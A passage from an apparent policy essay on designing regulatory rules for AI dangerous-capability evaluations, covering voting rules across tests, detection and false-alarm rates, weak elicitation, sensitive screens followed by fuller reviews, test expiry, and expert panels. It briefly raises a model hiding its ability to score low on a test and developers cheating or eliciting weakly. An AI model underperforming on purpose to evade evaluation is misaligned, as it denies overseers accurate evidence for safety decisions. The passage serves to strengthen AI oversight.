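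| Rule | False alarms among safe models | Detected if the tests share one capability | Detected if they measure separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 99.2% | 83.8% |
| Average of three | 27.1% | 99.9% | 73% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 89.6% | 15.4% |
| Average of three | 2.8% | 96% | 25% |

If the tests all measure one capability, the average works best at both false-alarm rates, because it uses the size of each score as well as whether it passed. This is the best argument for a combined score. If the tests measure separate skills, the any-one rule works best at the higher rate, because a model with only one dangerous skill can have a low average. At the lower rate, neither rule works well. To reduce false alarms, a regulator could keep the any-one rule and raise the pass mark on each test, rather than require a model to have two dangerous skills.

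The all-three rule would make more sense if the tests covered stages of a single attack and the attacker needed the model's help with every stage. But an attacker who can already do two stages needs help only with the third. Evaluators therefore have to define the threat model before they choose a voting rule.

### When weak elicitation hides the capability

The 80% detection rate also assumes competent elicitation. Suppose that with poor prompting and tools, a test detects only 40% of dangerous models and still clears 90% of safe ones. Before testing, the chance that a model is dangerous is 20%. A negative result lowers that chance to 5% if the test was run well, but only to 14% if it was run badly.

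One well-run test is better than several badly run ones. If a model fails three badly run tests, the chance that it is dangerous is still about 7%, even if the tests' errors are independent. The any-one rule with these three tests would detect 78.4% of dangerous models, slightly fewer than one well-run test would, and would cause nearly three times as many false alarms. In practice, the same team often runs all the tests with the same software, so a weakness in elicitation is likely to affect every result.

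### A test that triggers a fuller review

A rule can use a named test to decide which models need further testing, without treating the result as the definition of the capability. Vanschoren proposes an inexpensive screen for all general-purpose models, covering general capability and warning signs of manipulation and loss of control, to help decide which of them need targeted tests for particular hazards. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work in a similar way. HIV testing offers a precedent. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes how it usually starts with a very sensitive test, followed by a very specific one for people who test positive. The paper argues that this sequence means test developers don't have to create one perfect test.

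The weakness is that a model the screen misses never gets the fuller review. The pass mark on the screen should therefore be low, even though this sends many safe models to review. Suppose the review detects 90% of the dangerous models that reach it and clears 95% of the safe ones. With independent errors and 200 dangerous models in 1,000, the results would be:

| Screen | Models reviewed | Misses | False alarms |
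|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 80%, clears 90% | 240 | 56 | 4 |
| Detects 98%, clears 60% | 516 | 24 | 16 |
| No screen, review every model | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |

The more sensitive screen avoids almost half of the reviews and adds only about four misses compared with reviewing everything. The reviews are still the main expense. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. A laboratory trial costs millions, so a regulator could not run one for every model the screen flags. The fuller review would mostly have to use cheaper evidence, such as expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model.

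Vanschoren suggests shared testing facilities to reduce the cost for individual developers. A regulator would also have to decide whether developers can release models during a review. If they can, a slow review offers little protection, but if they can't, every false alarm from the screen delays a release.

### Expiry dates and rules for conflicts

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose revisions every six months, and Vanschoren would extend these to safety benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months as OpenAI's preferred coding benchmark, and SWE-bench Pro about five, so revising every six months isn't excessive. A test with an expiry date lapses unless somebody justifies keeping it, whereas a bad test with only a review date can remain in force because nobody acts.

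Replacing tests often makes long-term comparison harder and gives developers less notice of the rule. It also requires a steady supply of good new tests. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, it called for new benchmarks but didn't name a successor. A law with an expiry date would need a default for when no successor is ready, such as keeping existing safeguards in place until there is one. Otherwise a developer could benefit from delay.

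A regulator can also decide in advance what to do when results conflict. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose letting the regulator's score prevail when it is higher than the developer's. This discourages weak elicitation, but the regulator needs the staff and access to run the tests. The rule applies only when the regulator's score is higher, which is good evidence that the developer elicited too little, unless the score comes from leaked answers or cheating. The rule would need to state who checks for these and how to score attempts that cheat.

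Another approach is to follow the diabetes rules, under which doctors repeat the abnormal test and go by the repeat. This deals well with random error but poorly with a permanent fault in the test. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a further option, "believe the extreme", in which testers use a second test only when the first gives an indeterminate result. For AI, evaluators could accept a clearly low or high score and give a more expensive test only to models in between. This saves money, but it relies on the first test most at the extremes, where a very low score might mean that the model was hiding its ability.

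Fixing a rule beforehand has a drawback, because the people who write it can't foresee every kind of conflict. Fanshawe and colleagues also report that for some combinations of accuracy, cost and dependence, adding a test makes the whole sequence worse. A regulator would have to check the rule against past results before adopting it, and allow exceptions as long as it published the reasons.

### A panel that gives reasons

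Both Joint Research Centre studies propose a panel of experts from several disciplines. In one, the panel could oversee the selection of benchmarks, and in the other it would set the screening threshold for further tests. A regulator could also ask such a panel to judge individual models and explain its verdicts. The panel could notice that a benchmark had leaked or that a low score came from poor elicitation. A fixed rule would cover such problems only if the people who wrote it had anticipated them.

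*FUSE* proposes reporting a profile with a separate entry for each stage of misuse. One entry contains two numbers, how often a model gives no harmful help and how severe its help is when it gives any. Multiplying the compliance rate by severity would hide differences between models. A model that complies with 10% of harmful requests with an average severity of 0.8 would score 0.08, the same as a model that complies with 80% at an average severity of 0.1. The first model would worry a regulator more if someone could remove its refusals.

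A panel is slower than a pass mark, and its verdicts would be harder to predict. People with the right knowledge are scarce and often have ties to the companies they would judge. Outsiders can use the panel's published reasons to find mistakes, but only if the panel can publish enough of the evidence, and Anthropic's redactions show how difficult that can be.

A panel can also give fluent reasons for a decision without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes testing whether decision-makers understand a decision's purpose and the consequences of getting it wrong, although its worked example doesn't yet include the argument for this part. Members of a panel on dangerous capabilities could, for example, be asked to state how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss before they see any scores. Outsiders could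 then compare the panel's verdicts with that ratio.
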